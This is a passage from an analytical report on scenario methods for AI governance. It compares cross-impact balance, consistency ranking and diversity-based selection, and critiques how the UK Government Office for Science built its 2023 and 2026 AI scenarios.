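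The effect of no coordination on capacity matters just as much. The example scores it as zero, but a hurried team might assume that if binding coordination favours strong capacity by 2, no coordination must favour weak capacity by 2. With that single change, weak capacity wins under intense rivalry by 2 points to 1, even if rivalry favours strong capacity, and the two ends of the axis are again the only consistent worlds.

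Weimer-Jehle proves that whenever every score in a matrix has such a mirror image, the mirror image of any consistent scenario is also consistent. A team that mirrors its scores out of habit will therefore find both ends of the composite axis whenever it finds one. His book lists "bipolar portfolios", sets of scenarios with two opposite poles, among the difficulties of CIB practice. Before accepting such a portfolio as a finding about the world, the team should check that it had a separate reason for each mirrored score.

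### Unstable worlds over a few years

The strict CCA matrix rules out binding coordination with either weak capacity or intense rivalry, which leaves five of the eight configurations. CIB keeps only two of those five under either sign.

| Configuration | CCA | CIB if rivalry weakens capacity | CIB if rivalry strengthens capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, binding, low | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Strong, none, low | Kept | Removed | Removed |
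| Strong, none, intense | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Weak, none, low | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Weak, none, intense | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Strong, binding, intense | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Weak, binding, low | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Weak, binding, intense | Removed | Removed | Removed |

CIB removes impossible worlds and also worlds that the scores would push into a different state. For example, it removes both worlds with low rivalry and no coordination, because the lack of agreements favours intense rivalry by 1. This is reasonable if distrust builds up without agreements, but that could take a decade.

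CIB results do not show how long such changes take. Ross and colleagues stress that a unit of time in these models does not correspond to a year or any other calendar period, and that this problem affects every approach based on CIB. They suggest asking the experts for one estimate, such as how long the fastest variable would take to respond noticeably to a shock. The time scale, like the scores, would then rest on expert judgement.

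Discarding every unstable world would be a mistake in a plan that covers only a few years. Governments need time to pass laws, hire inspectors and negotiate treaties, and meanwhile the variables can remain in a combination that the scores do not support. The present may be such a combination. If intense rivalry favours strong capacity, the strict coding of late 2026 (weak, none, intense) is inconsistent. Ruling out the present would prove that a verdict was wrong in CCA, but in CIB it could also mean that change is coming, in this case towards stronger government control of AI developers.

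The case for stability is stronger over longer periods. An investment meant to last decades should probably not depend on a combination that other conditions are steadily undermining. Stability also matters if the levels describe trends, such as growing supervision, because a trend has to continue for some time to be worth building a scenario around.

A team can adapt the test to a short horizon by holding slow variables fixed. Suppose that capacity cannot change much before the end of the planning period. The team then requires only coordination and rivalry to be stable and accepts either level of capacity as given. Three worlds pass:

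- strong capacity, binding coordination and low rivalry
- strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry
- weak capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry

The disputed score has no effect on this result, because it only concerns changes in capacity.

Alternatively, the team can tolerate a small inconsistency. Weimer-Jehle's book includes a significance threshold for this. With the original scores, the smallest possible inconsistency is 2, and accepting it would add three configurations: strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry; weak capacity, no coordination and low rivalry; and strong capacity, binding coordination and intense rivalry. CCA removed the last of these only under its strict verdicts.

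For a horizon of a few years, CIB is therefore more useful for describing the worlds left after CCA than for eliminating more of them. It shows which ones could last and which variable is likely to change first in the others. A policy team can then prepare for an unstable world and for what might follow it.

### Adding up consistency ratings

In an approach intermediate between the verdicts of CCA and the directed scores of CIB, experts rate how well each pair of levels fits together, and analysts use the ratings to compare whole configurations. Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, started from such ratings, developed faster ways to pick a few scenarios from all the combinations, and tested them on a large case study.

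The simplest way to rate a configuration is to add the ratings of its pairs. A good fit in one pair can then offset a bad fit in another, which may suit a team that wants a ranking. The total can also hide a serious problem, so the team should still delete any configuration with an impossible pair, however high its total.

The invented scores show another weakness. To turn them into ratings without direction, add the two influences within each pair of levels. Strong capacity favours binding coordination by 1 and binding coordination favours strong capacity by 2, for instance, so this pair gets a rating of 3. If intense rivalry favours strong capacity, the three highest totals are:

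| Configuration | Capacity–coordination | Coordination–rivalry | Capacity–rivalry | Total | Consistent in CIB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, binding, low | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Weak, none, intense | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | No |
| Strong, none, intense | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

A team that picked the two highest totals would choose the ends of the composite axis, even though capacity is under pressure to change in the second configuration. That configuration's total is high because weak capacity and intense rivalry both strongly favour the absence of agreements, and this support outweighs the pressure on capacity. CIB tests each variable separately, so it removes this configuration and keeps the one with the third-highest total.

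The two approaches agree more closely when all influences are equally strong in both directions. Weimer-Jehle proves that the configuration with the highest total is then always consistent. Every other consistent configuration is a local peak, meaning no change in a single variable would raise its total. Additive ratings are therefore a reasonable shortcut when influences are mutual, but risky when one variable drives another and is little affected by it.

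### Are the scores numbers or just ranks?

When experts score one influence 1 and another 2, they usually mean only that the second is stronger, not that it is exactly twice as strong. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that CIB nevertheless adds these ordinal scores as if the distances between them were meaningful. They therefore see a consistent scenario as a panel's collective judgement, not an equilibrium estimated from data.

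Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the results, and neither does multiplying all the influences on one variable. Suppose one group of experts scores every influence on coordination, and another scores every influence on capacity. If the first group inflates all its scores by the same factor, the consistent scenarios stay the same. This is a good reason to divide the work by the variable that receives the influence. If the experts instead divided it by the source, the variable assigned to a group that used larger numbers would outweigh the others in every sum.

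Ross and colleagues warn that stretching some steps of the scale more than others would change which scenarios are consistent. This does not happen in the worked example, because no sum there weighs several small influences against one larger one. In the configuration of strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry, coordination receives a push of 1 towards "binding" and 2 towards "none", so "none" scores higher however much stronger a 2 is than a 1.

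The result can become arbitrary once there are more variables. Suppose that a recent AI accident also favours binding coordination by 1.

| What the scores 1 and 2 are really worth | Net support for binding coordination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Tie |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | No coordination |
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | Binding coordination |

All three rows preserve the experts' ranking of the influences, but one produces a tie and the other two produce opposite outcomes. Analysts can check for this problem by repeating the calculation with different scores and noting which scenarios disappear. They can also ask the experts directly whether an accident and strong capacity together would outweigh intense rivalry. This is a difficult question, but if nobody asks it, the choice of scores determines the answer implicitly.

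### Indirect influence and resistance to change

In the invented matrix, low rivalry has no direct influence on capacity, but it favours binding coordination, which favours strong capacity. Someone who looked only at the direct scores would therefore underestimate how much easing international rivalry could strengthen domestic supervision.

Researchers have long tried to count such chains. Broll, Blumberg and Weber (2020), in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, describe several methods. One of them, MICMAC, dates from 1973. It records only whether one factor influences another, then multiplies the matrix by itself until the ranking of the factors settles, which does not always happen. A later method, ADVIAN, also records the strength of each influence, from 0 to 3. Broll and colleagues used a modified version of ADVIAN to find the factors that drive the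 German electricity system more than they respond to it. They then applied CIB to those factors and obtained four scenarios up to 2050. This greatly reduces the scoring, because experts assess individual levels only for the factors that matter most.

Ross and colleagues calculate indirect influence separately for each consistent scenario. They use the scores between the levels present in that scenario and assume that any variable pushed away from its level tends to return. They scale the scores down so that a disturbance eventually dies out, and add up the effects along all chains of influence. Economists use the same mathematics to calculate how demand for one product spreads through its suppliers.

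One test of the approach used an energy-transition matrix with 15 variables and five consistent scenarios. In the net-zero scenario, sustained upward pressure on concern about energy security ultimately lowered that concern through its effects on the other variables. This reversal was not visible in any individual score. A monitoring team that saw it might wrongly conclude that its policy had failed.

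The researchers also measured how much sustained outside pressure is needed to move from one consistent scenario to another. Moving from the net-zero scenario to an intermediate one required 4.22 units, while the reverse required 4.82, or 14% more. Counting the variables that differ between the two scenarios gives the same distance in both directions.

The worked example has a cruder version of this asymmetry. With the original scores, "no coordination" has a consistency value of 8 at the badly governed end of the axis, while "binding coordination" has a value of 4 at the well-governed end. On these scores, governments would find it harder to start a treaty than to abandon one. Rivalry has a value of 2 at both ends, so it is easier to change than either coordination state.

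These measures are better for broad comparisons than for exact estimates of difficulty. Ross and colleagues make assumptions about how variables return to equilibrium, and their calculation describes the network around the starting scenario even when the destination is very different. In one comparison between a fossil-fuel scenario and the net-zero scenario, the move towards net zero was easier than the reverse when they calculated both directly (9.25 against 9.53), but harder when they routed both through an intermediate scenario (10.88 against 10.28). The broad division into easy and difficult transitions held in this check and when they varied the calculation's other settings.

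### Linking national and international scales

Domestic capacity describes individual governments, while coordination and rivalry describe relations between them. The running field puts all three in one matrix, but a national ministry may want to take the international situation as given and focus on domestic variables. Whether it can do so depends on how much its country influences the rest of the world.

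Kemp-Benedict and colleagues turn this into a test of whether global scenarios can serve as fixed conditions for a national study. They can if they can absorb any disturbance that the country and its neighbours are likely to cause. The researchers consider this plausible for Jamaica, whose regional bloc has little influence on the world economy. It is questionable for Denmark because it belongs to the EU, which may be able to move the world from one scenario to another.

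A hypothetical global matrix for trade, security and economic performance had four consistent scenarios among its 36 configurations. The researchers then allowed disturbances of up to three points on each variable. The four scenarios merged into two groups, a stagnant, nationalist world and a growing, more open one, because these disturbances could move the world between scenarios within a group but not from one group to the other. The researchers replaced the three global variables with one variable whose levels were these two groups, and linked it to regional and national variables.

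The simplified matrix gave 15 consistent scenarios, compared with 20 from the full matrix (18 after merging duplicates). It kept most of the important scenarios, and those it missed had attracted less than 5% of the starting points. However, the share of starting points leading to each remaining scenario changed considerably.

In an AI analysis, a ministry in a small country could probably treat rivalry between the United States and China as fixed, but the US government could not, because its own export controls are part of that rivalry. In the worked example, rivalry has a consistency value of 2 in every consistent world, whether the disputed score is positive or negative. A government that could push rivalry more than 1 point towards the opposite level could therefore change it.

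A team advising one of the great powers should instead give each of them its own capacity variable. With three levels per variable, this doubles the number of scores from 54 to 108. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues also describe how Schweizer and Kurniawan reduced the computation by exploiting the many zeros in a matrix that links different scales. In one of their examples, two regions influence the world but not each other. That would be a poor model of the United States and China, which respond directly to each other's AI policies.

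A team using CIB can still merge variables carelessly at the global level. The Cascade Institute's model of interacting global crises has a single variable for global governance, with the levels "minimal engagement", "bloc consolidation", "multilateral cooperation" and "thick global governance". Bloc consolidation suggests close coordination within blocs and rivalry between them, so this level seems to describe two conditions. A model with only this variable could not distinguish a tense standoff between blocs from a relaxed one.

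The procedure of Kemp-Benedict and colleagues is more careful because it merges variables only after testing which combinations are stable. In the worked example, coordination and rivalry line up in every consistent world under either sign, but capacity does not. A small country's ministry could therefore combine coordination and rivalry into one international variable and keep domestic capacity separate, if it trusted the scores and expected the unstable combinations to pass quickly.

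## Choosing a few scenarios from the configurations that remain

The strict consistency check leaves 22 of the running example's 27 configurations. A team that spent three hours on each would need 66 hours, so it has to shorten the list again, this time by discarding futures it considers possible. It can group similar configurations, look for the set whose members differ most from each other, rank configurations by consistency, or vote.

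### Grouping configurations into classes

Johansen grouped combinations in his work for the Norwegian chief of defence. His consistency check had left 12 combinations of actor, goal, method and means. He wanted a few scenario classes that together covered every external security challenge to Norway. He started with the most demanding combination and worked down the list, merging combinations that resembled each other or whose differences had no practical use.

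| Class | Combinations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of Norway with large-scale military force |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses limited force to seize territory, deny access to an area, or attack infrastructure or the population |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state demands concessions through shows of force or economic sanctions |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or the population |
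| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for gain |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state's forces exercise or gather intelligence |

Planners use the classes to identify which tasks the armed forces must be able to perform. They then write specific cases within a class, varying details such as the scale and timing of an attack, to work out what forces those tasks require.

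Grouping aims for complete coverage by putting every surviving combination in a class, but it hides differences within each class. For example, the class of coercive diplomacy includes both military manoeuvres and economic sanctions, and a navy can do little about sanctions.

The classes also cover only what is in the morphological field. In the 12 combinations, a state attacks infrastructure only with military force, so sabotage by a government's civilian hackers is hard to place. Johansen accepts that nobody can be certain such a list is complete.

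A governance team could group its 22 configurations by what restrains AI developers:

- a binding treaty (4 configurations)
- strong national supervision without a binding treaty (6)
- neither of these, with intense rivalry (4)
- neither of these, with low or managed rivalry (8)

The group of configurations with strong national supervision includes some in which the great powers get along well and others in which they keep tightening export controls against each other. An official designing an inspectorate might accept one scenario for both, but a diplomat would probably want two.

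### Choosing the set whose members differ most

The distance between two configurations is the number of variables on which they differ. A world with weak capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry is at distance 1 from the same world with strong capacity, and at distance 3 from a world with strong capacity, binding coordination and low rivalry.

Suppose the team wants four scenarios, with the smallest distance between any two of them as large as possible. It cannot achieve 3, because capacity has only three levels. At least two of the four scenarios must have the same capacity, so they differ on at most two variables. The best possible smallest distance is therefore 2, which this set achieves:

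| Scenario | Capacity | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Weak | None | Intense |
| Treaty | Strong | Binding | Low |
| Fortress | Strong | Limited | Intense |
| Patchwork | Partial | None | Managed |

The six distances are:

| | Treaty | Fortress | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Treaty | | 2 | 3 |
| Fortress | | | 3 |

Race and Treaty are the two ends of the composite axis. They are as far apart as two configurations can be, but only 11 of the 22 configurations, including themselves, are within one change of either. Adding Fortress and Patchwork raises this to 19.

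Adding the midpoint of the axis (partial capacity, limited coordination and managed rivalry) to the two ends would raise the number of configurations covered to 18 with only three stories, so a composite axis with a midpoint does well by this measure. However, the four configurations it still misses, including Fortress, all combine the best-governed level of one variable with the worst-governed level of another.

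Distance does not identify a single best set. There are 7,315 ways to choose four of the 22 configurations, and 1,102 of them have a smallest distance of 2. Only 360 of those use all nine levels. For example, every pair in the following set differs on exactly two variables, but the set has no partial capacity, no binding coordination and no managed rivalry:

- weak capacity, no coordination, low rivalry
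- weak capacity, limited coordination, intense rivalry
- strong capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
- strong capacity, limited coordination, low rivalry

Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, criticise distance-based methods for such omissions, because participants had judged the missing levels relevant and plausible. In the running example, the team can avoid them by choosing a set with the highest total distance, 15, because only sets that use all nine levels reach it.

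Maximising distance also rules out useful comparisons. A set whose scenarios are all at least 2 apart cannot contain both Race and an otherwise identical world with strong capacity. A ministry that wants to know what inspectors achieve during an arms race needs to compare those two worlds.

The result also depends on how the team measures distance. The count above treats a change from weak to partial capacity as being as large as a change from weak to strong. If the team counts steps between levels instead, the best possible smallest distance is 3 steps. One set that achieves it is:

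- strong capacity, binding coordination, low rivalry
- strong capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
- weak capacity, no coordination, low rivalry
- weak capacity, limited coordination, intense rivalry

This set contains more extreme worlds and omits both partial capacity and managed rivalry.

### Published methods for finding diverse sets

*Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes a method meant to reduce this dependence on definitions. The method looks for sets of scenarios that remain diverse even if the team is unsure how to define its variables and levels, or what participants would consider a real difference. CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, and its partners used the method's software for scenarios about regional environmental change, food security and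 livelihoods. This shows that the method is practical, but not that it led to better plans.

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* recommends maximally diverse sets to remedy two common faults: conservative sets, in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and unbalanced sets, which mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily.

Tietje's *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* uses three selection methods, one of which uses a distance measure for whole sets. He applied all three to the same large case and treated the similarity of their choices as evidence that the methods were valid. Their agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but all three could still miss a scenario that matters to the user.

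Choosing scenarios only for diversity ignores the policy being tested. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016), Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues therefore combine diversity with a search for scenarios that reveal a policy's weaknesses. For example, the earlier plan for national AI safety institutes to exchange incident reports fails if capacity is weak or rivalry is intense. At least one of these conditions holds in 10 of the 22 configurations. A team could choose diverse scenarios from those ten, then add one or two in which the plan works.

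In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) treat the uncertainties as jointly normal and choose scenarios along the distribution's principal components, the independent directions in which futures vary most. Their method needs relatively few numerical judgements. In the earlier model with equal correlations, the first principal component is the composite axis. The method would therefore start with scenarios at the two ends of that axis, and the team would get scenarios off the axis only by also using the smaller components.

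### Ranking by consistency

Another option is to keep the configurations whose levels fit together best. Seeve and Vilkkumaa rate each pair of levels from −3 to +3, average the ratings for each configuration and keep the highest-scoring few thousand. They then look for the smallest set of these configurations that includes every level. If several sets tie for smallest, they prefer the one whose least consistent member has the highest average.

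This guarantees that every level appears, but not that unusual combinations do. In the running example, three configurations are enough to use all nine levels. Of the 22 that remain, 16 sets of three do this, and one of those sets is the three steps of the composite axis. In the earlier example with added ratings, the two ends of that axis also had the highest totals. A team could therefore keep its variables separate, apply this method carefully and still choose only scenarios on that axis.

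Simple verdicts barely distinguish the configurations. Under the strict verdicts, 20 of the 22 contain only pairs rated as a good fit, so they tie for first.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa tested their approach in a 2017 project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which prepares the country for disruptions to essential supplies. The team defined ten variables with four levels each, giving about a million combinations, and rated 720 pairs of levels. An algorithm then selected the 10,000 most consistent combinations.

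The algorithm could also have found four combinations that together used every level, but the client wanted five scenarios and wanted them to include some levels that the most consistent combinations might not contain. The team therefore made the final choice by hand, using a two-dimensional map that placed similar combinations close together. The map captured only about 31% of the variation between combinations, and it did not show most of the difference between two of the five chosen scenarios. Choosing by eye from such a map can therefore exclude a distinctive scenario because it looks too similar to another.

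Participants told the researchers informally that they liked keeping all the relevant variables instead of choosing two at the start. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report that other organisations have since used the method, including Shell, the company most closely associated with the two-by-two matrix.

### Letting experts vote

Voting, which some AI scenario projects have used, selects the configurations with the most support. It is quick and can draw on knowledge that the variables leave out. But the most popular configurations may be nearly the same. If most experts are worried about an arms race, the four winners might all have intense rivalry and differ only in whether capacity is weak or partial and whether coordination is absent or limited. Voting would also leave out a world that two experts consider vital and everyone else ignores.

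The team can reduce the duplication by voting in rounds. After each round, it takes the winner and every configuration at distance 1 from it off the ballot. If Race won first, for example, five other configurations would also be removed. The configurations in the final set would then be at least distance 2 apart, and the experts would still decide which worlds matter most. Letting each expert nominate one unpopular world and explain why it belongs in the set would also help.

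### Generating one story for each outcome

A configuration describes an end state but not how the world gets there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, to generate the path. Analysts specify the starting situation, what each actor wants, which events can happen, and what each event requires and changes. They also choose the variables that distinguish outcomes and limit the number of events. The program returns one chain of events for each different outcome it can reach.

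In each chain, actors must have a reason for what they do, and events must connect causally. The outcome must change something the user cares about and differ from what the user already expects. The program doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar futures gain no advantage from seeming more probable.

The researchers tried this on possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes. Five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had actually fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two had not, nor had any of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight outcomes.

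Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But Russia-Ukraine and Iran-Israel were obvious choices in 2021, and the researchers built the model after the wars had happened. They present this comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test. The stories were also less accurate than the list of pairs. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first.

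A second study covered disruptions to four shipping routes. For the Suez Canal, the program found both the March 2021 closure and the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023. The researchers did not count the closure as a success because they had used it to calibrate the model. The program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 because its model required too many late deliveries before a factory stopped. It found the diversion from the Panama Canal but attributed it to a blockage instead of a drought.

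The limit on the number of events restricts which outcomes the program can find, and users may not notice this. In the war study, the program found five outcomes with a limit of four events and 11 with a limit of seven. The program also keeps only one route to each outcome. In an AI model, governments might reach the same treaty through patient negotiation or in a panic after an accident. The program would show only one of these routes, although they would require very different preparations. The program also treats outcomes as distinct if they differ on just one variable, so a user who wants four clearly different scenarios still has to choose among them.

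### Does this achieve more than a two-by-two matrix?

A two-by-two matrix gives four scenarios and takes less work than a morphological analysis that ends with four or five. One way to check whether the extra work gains anything is to compare the scenarios from both methods on the same variables.

The earlier matrix combined the two ends of the governance axis with slow and fast AI progress. Its two strong-governance stories differ only in pace, as do its two weak-governance stories, so the smallest distance between stories is 1. If the team adds pace to the four scenarios chosen by distance, with slow progress in Race and Treaty and fast progress in Fortress and Patchwork, the smallest distance is 3. Both sets have four stories, but the new set covers four combinations of the governance variables instead of two.

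The matrix does have an advantage if the team mainly wants to know how pace affects a policy, because it changes pace while keeping governance the same. In the other set, several conditions change at once, so the team would need an extra scenario to isolate the effect of pace.

*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to find diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenario sets. It reports advantages over scenario matrices, generic archetypes and clustering in a test on Schelling's segregation model, a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods divide. However, researchers can run a simulation many times to see which outcomes a scenario set misses, which they cannot do for AI governance.

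A team that starts with the full field also keeps a list of the 18 configurations it did not write up. The team can quickly check whether a policy that works in all four stories would fail in one of the others. If events move the world towards an unwritten configuration, the team can write that story without starting again. A team that uses a matrix has no such list because it reduces the variables before looking at their combinations.

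The sceptic is right if the team chooses only the two ends of the composite axis and worlds close to them, because a matrix would have produced much the same stories sooner. The extra work is small in the running example, where judging all 27 pairs at two minutes each takes less than an hour. At the same pace, the 720 pairs in the Finnish project would take 24 hours, too long for a group with only a day or two.

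## How published AI scenario exercises used morphological analysis

The UK Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, have both used morphological analysis to build AI scenarios and have published their methods. Both excluded some futures because the conditions in them seemed incompatible, and others because they seemed less useful to policymakers. Anyone who reuses the scenarios needs to know which reason applied, because a future excluded as less useful could still happen.

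### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office (GO-Science) developed its first set of scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the team clustered 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. The team gave each of the five two extremes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science called these extremes an unrealistically binary simplification and used them only to narrow down the combinations, adding detail back when it wrote the stories.

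The clustering merged coordination and rivalry into one dimension, "Global cooperation", before anyone had judged any combinations. This dimension covered cooperation on AI, cooperation on other issues such as climate change, the level of conflict in the world, and reliance on global supply chains. At the cooperative end, countries align their regulations, share resources and fight less. A world in which rivals sign an AI agreement while their conflict worsens fits neither end of the dimension.

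Domestic capacity was not an axis. Because GO-Science left new UK policy out of the scenarios, it had good reason to omit British powers over AI developers. That reason does not extend to American or Chinese powers, which British officials cannot choose.

The team then compared each end of every axis with the ends of the other axes, which gives 40 pairs, and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen of the 32 combinations (41%) remained. A few excluded pairs can eliminate this many combinations. For example, if an analyst lists the five axes in a row and forbids any two neighbours from both being at their high end, this excludes only four of the 40 pairs but leaves 13 combinations.

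Finally, experts voted on the 13 to help identify five that were diverse and interesting. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts over the whole project.

### Did the most coherent futures win?

GO-Science also published the outcomes that its experts considered "most strongly coherent" with each end of each axis. For example, they associated safe systems with high use, because people are more willing to use AI they trust. Counting each association once, the list contains 14 of the 40 pairs. GO-Science presents these pairs as examples of how outcomes might be correlated, so a pair missing from the list is not necessarily incoherent.

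Comparing the list with the final scenarios shows roughly how much coherence affected the choice. GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. A 5 on the access axis means open access. In the last column below, scores of 1 and 2 count as one end of an axis, scores of 4 and 5 count as the other, and scores of 3 are ignored.

| Scenario (2023) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Pairs on the experts' list |
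|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 of 6 |

"AI Disappoints" contains none of the listed pairs. The experts expected weak AI to go with open access, because smaller developers would catch up, and low use to go with unsafe systems. In this scenario, a few companies control weak AI, and the systems are safe but little used. The scenario is still easy to imagine, which suggests that the team used consistency to remove bad combinations rather than to rank the good ones. Ranking them by this list would probably have excluded this one.

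Only three combinations contain six of the listed pairs, and none contains more. One is "Unpredictable Advanced AI", and another is the same world with low capability. The third combines high capability, controlled access, safe systems, high use and high cooperation. Nothing like it appears in the final set, where no scenario scores above 3 on cooperation.

GO-Science says it deliberately avoided largely favourable scenarios because most of its experts thought such a future would require policy intervention. This design choice excluded more than was needed to keep UK policy out of the scenarios, since the United States, China and the EU could agree on shared rules without any British initiative. No scenario included such rules, so a department could not use the set to check whether its plans still made sense in a world that had them.

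The list also contains a conflict that no pairwise check can settle. The experts associated high capability with controlled access, because advanced models need the resources of large companies. They associated controlled access with high cooperation, because governments can more easily agree on systems that few people control. But they associated high capability with low cooperation, because it could start an arms race. No scenario with high capability can satisfy all three. With CIB, the experts would have had to judge which influence on cooperation is stronger.

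### What changed in the 2026 update

The Government Office for Science says its June 2026 scenarios use the same methodology as its 2023 set, but it describes the pairwise test, the shortlist and the vote only for the 2023 set. For the update, it reports reviewing the variables, rewriting the evidence, redefining the axes, and testing the new stories in workshops and peer review, which suggests that it did not repeat the pruning.

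Repeating the 2023 analysis for the update would have required new judgements. The update has six variables, so using only the two extremes of each gives 64 combinations and 60 pairs. Twenty of those pairs involve labour displacement, which had no axis of its own in 2023. The office also defines its axes as five-point scales. The 2023 scenarios already had scores from 1 to 5, but the team had tested only the extremes. Using all five levels gives 15,625 combinations and 375 pairs.

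Four of the five new scenarios have a close predecessor in the old set, and ten of the 20 comparable scores have changed. The office says it made most of the larger changes to suit the stories. For example, it lowered safety in "Take-Off" from 4 to 1, partly to absorb themes from "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a scenario it dropped. This puts "Take-Off" at the opposite end of the safety axis, so it is no longer the combination that passed the test and won votes in 2023. The new version is arguably more coherent, since the 2023 experts associated high capability with less safety. But the evidence that it is coherent is that reviewers accepted the story, and good writing can make an odd combination seem natural.

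Labour displacement and adoption are correlated, but scoring them separately let the team distinguish between two high-adoption worlds. "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off" both score 4 on adoption, but displacement is 2 in the first, where wages rise and unemployment is stable, and 5 in the second, where unemployment exceeds recession levels. With a single variable, the team would have had to give both worlds the same score or misleadingly call one of them a low-adoption world.

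The office also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power and data, from the access variable to capability, explaining that constraints have a "more direct correlation" with capability. Shortages do slow AI progress, but the correlation applies to training new models more than to running them. In "Slow Burn", where capability is lowest, computing power does not limit adoption, while in "Augmented Growth", where progress continues, companies have to ration their use of AI because they cannot get enough of it. A reader who used the capability score to predict shortages would therefore expect them in the wrong scenario, at least for companies that use AI.

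"Augmented Growth" is a new scenario that scores 5 on cooperation. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Both this addition and the earlier decision to leave out the cooperative end of the axis were based on views of what policymakers needed to see.

### One score for several kinds of world

The 2026 stories are detailed enough to separate the factors that the cooperation score combines. They also describe how much control governments have over AI developers, although the office classifies this under "distribution and model access".

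| Scenario (2026) | Cooperation score | Relations between states | Government control of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Competition and more trade controls, but no major escalation | Not a theme |
| Open Frontier | 2 | US and Chinese spheres of influence, export controls, conflict in East Asia | Western rules carry little weight over leading Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies share safety standards, while rivalry continues | US government steers companies without owning them |
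| Transformation Economy | 1 | Most countries depend on a few foreign suppliers | US government steers companies without owning them |
| Take-Off | 1 | Arms race as tense as the Cold War | US public-private partnership, and a nationalised Chinese AI sector |

"Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" both have a cooperation score of 1, but for different reasons. In "Take-Off", states behave recklessly because even a small lead could leave an opponent defenceless. In "Transformation Economy", countries like the UK have lost their bargaining power, and the story mentions no arms race. "Open Frontier" has high tensions and regional conflict, and its rivalry seems more intense than in "Transformation Economy", yet its cooperation score is higher, so a diplomat who sorted the scenarios by score would prepare for the wrong dangers.

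The office also changed the cooperative end of the scale. In 2023, it included less conflict. In 2026, rivalry persists even there, so the scale no longer has a level for low rivalry. This is defensible if nobody expects rivalry to fade by 2030, and the office does list continued global competition among its key findings. But it makes rivalry partly a background assumption, and the levels now differ mostly in whether states can agree despite it.

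Even a score of 5 might correspond to little coordination in the running field, where coordination requires joint action by the great powers that host frontier developers. The standards in "Augmented Growth" are mainly an arrangement among allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. The story also mentions international limits on military AI, which some countries are suspected of evading. If China takes part in those limits, coordination is "limited" or perhaps "binding". If it doesn't, coordination could be "none".

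The degree of government control, shown in the last column of the table, does not follow the cooperation score. The US government has the same degree of control in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", although cooperation is at opposite ends of the scale in these scenarios. In "Take-Off", governments have more control than in any other scenario, and rivalry is at its worst. This resembles the configuration of strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry, which was stable in the worked CIB example only if rivalry strengthens capacity. The office evidently considered that effect plausible.

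"Take-Off" is unsafe despite the state's strong capacity. The partnership that controls the leading systems dismisses safety concerns because it is in a race, and the state could stop a dangerous project but prefers not to. A composite governance axis has no obvious place for this combination, and the office's set includes it only because the writers worked it into a story. Government control has no score, so a user who compares the scenarios by their charts will not see that it varies.

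Definitions can change again when other people adopt a scenario set. The Department of Health and Social Care used three of the 2026 scenarios, "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and assumed high AI capability. It reinterpreted global cooperation as whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That makes sense for a health system, but a judgement about arms races and safety is little help in deciding whether buying foreign software is compatible with safe systems. A department that redefines a variable needs to judge every pair that includes it again.

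### Nine yes-or-no variables

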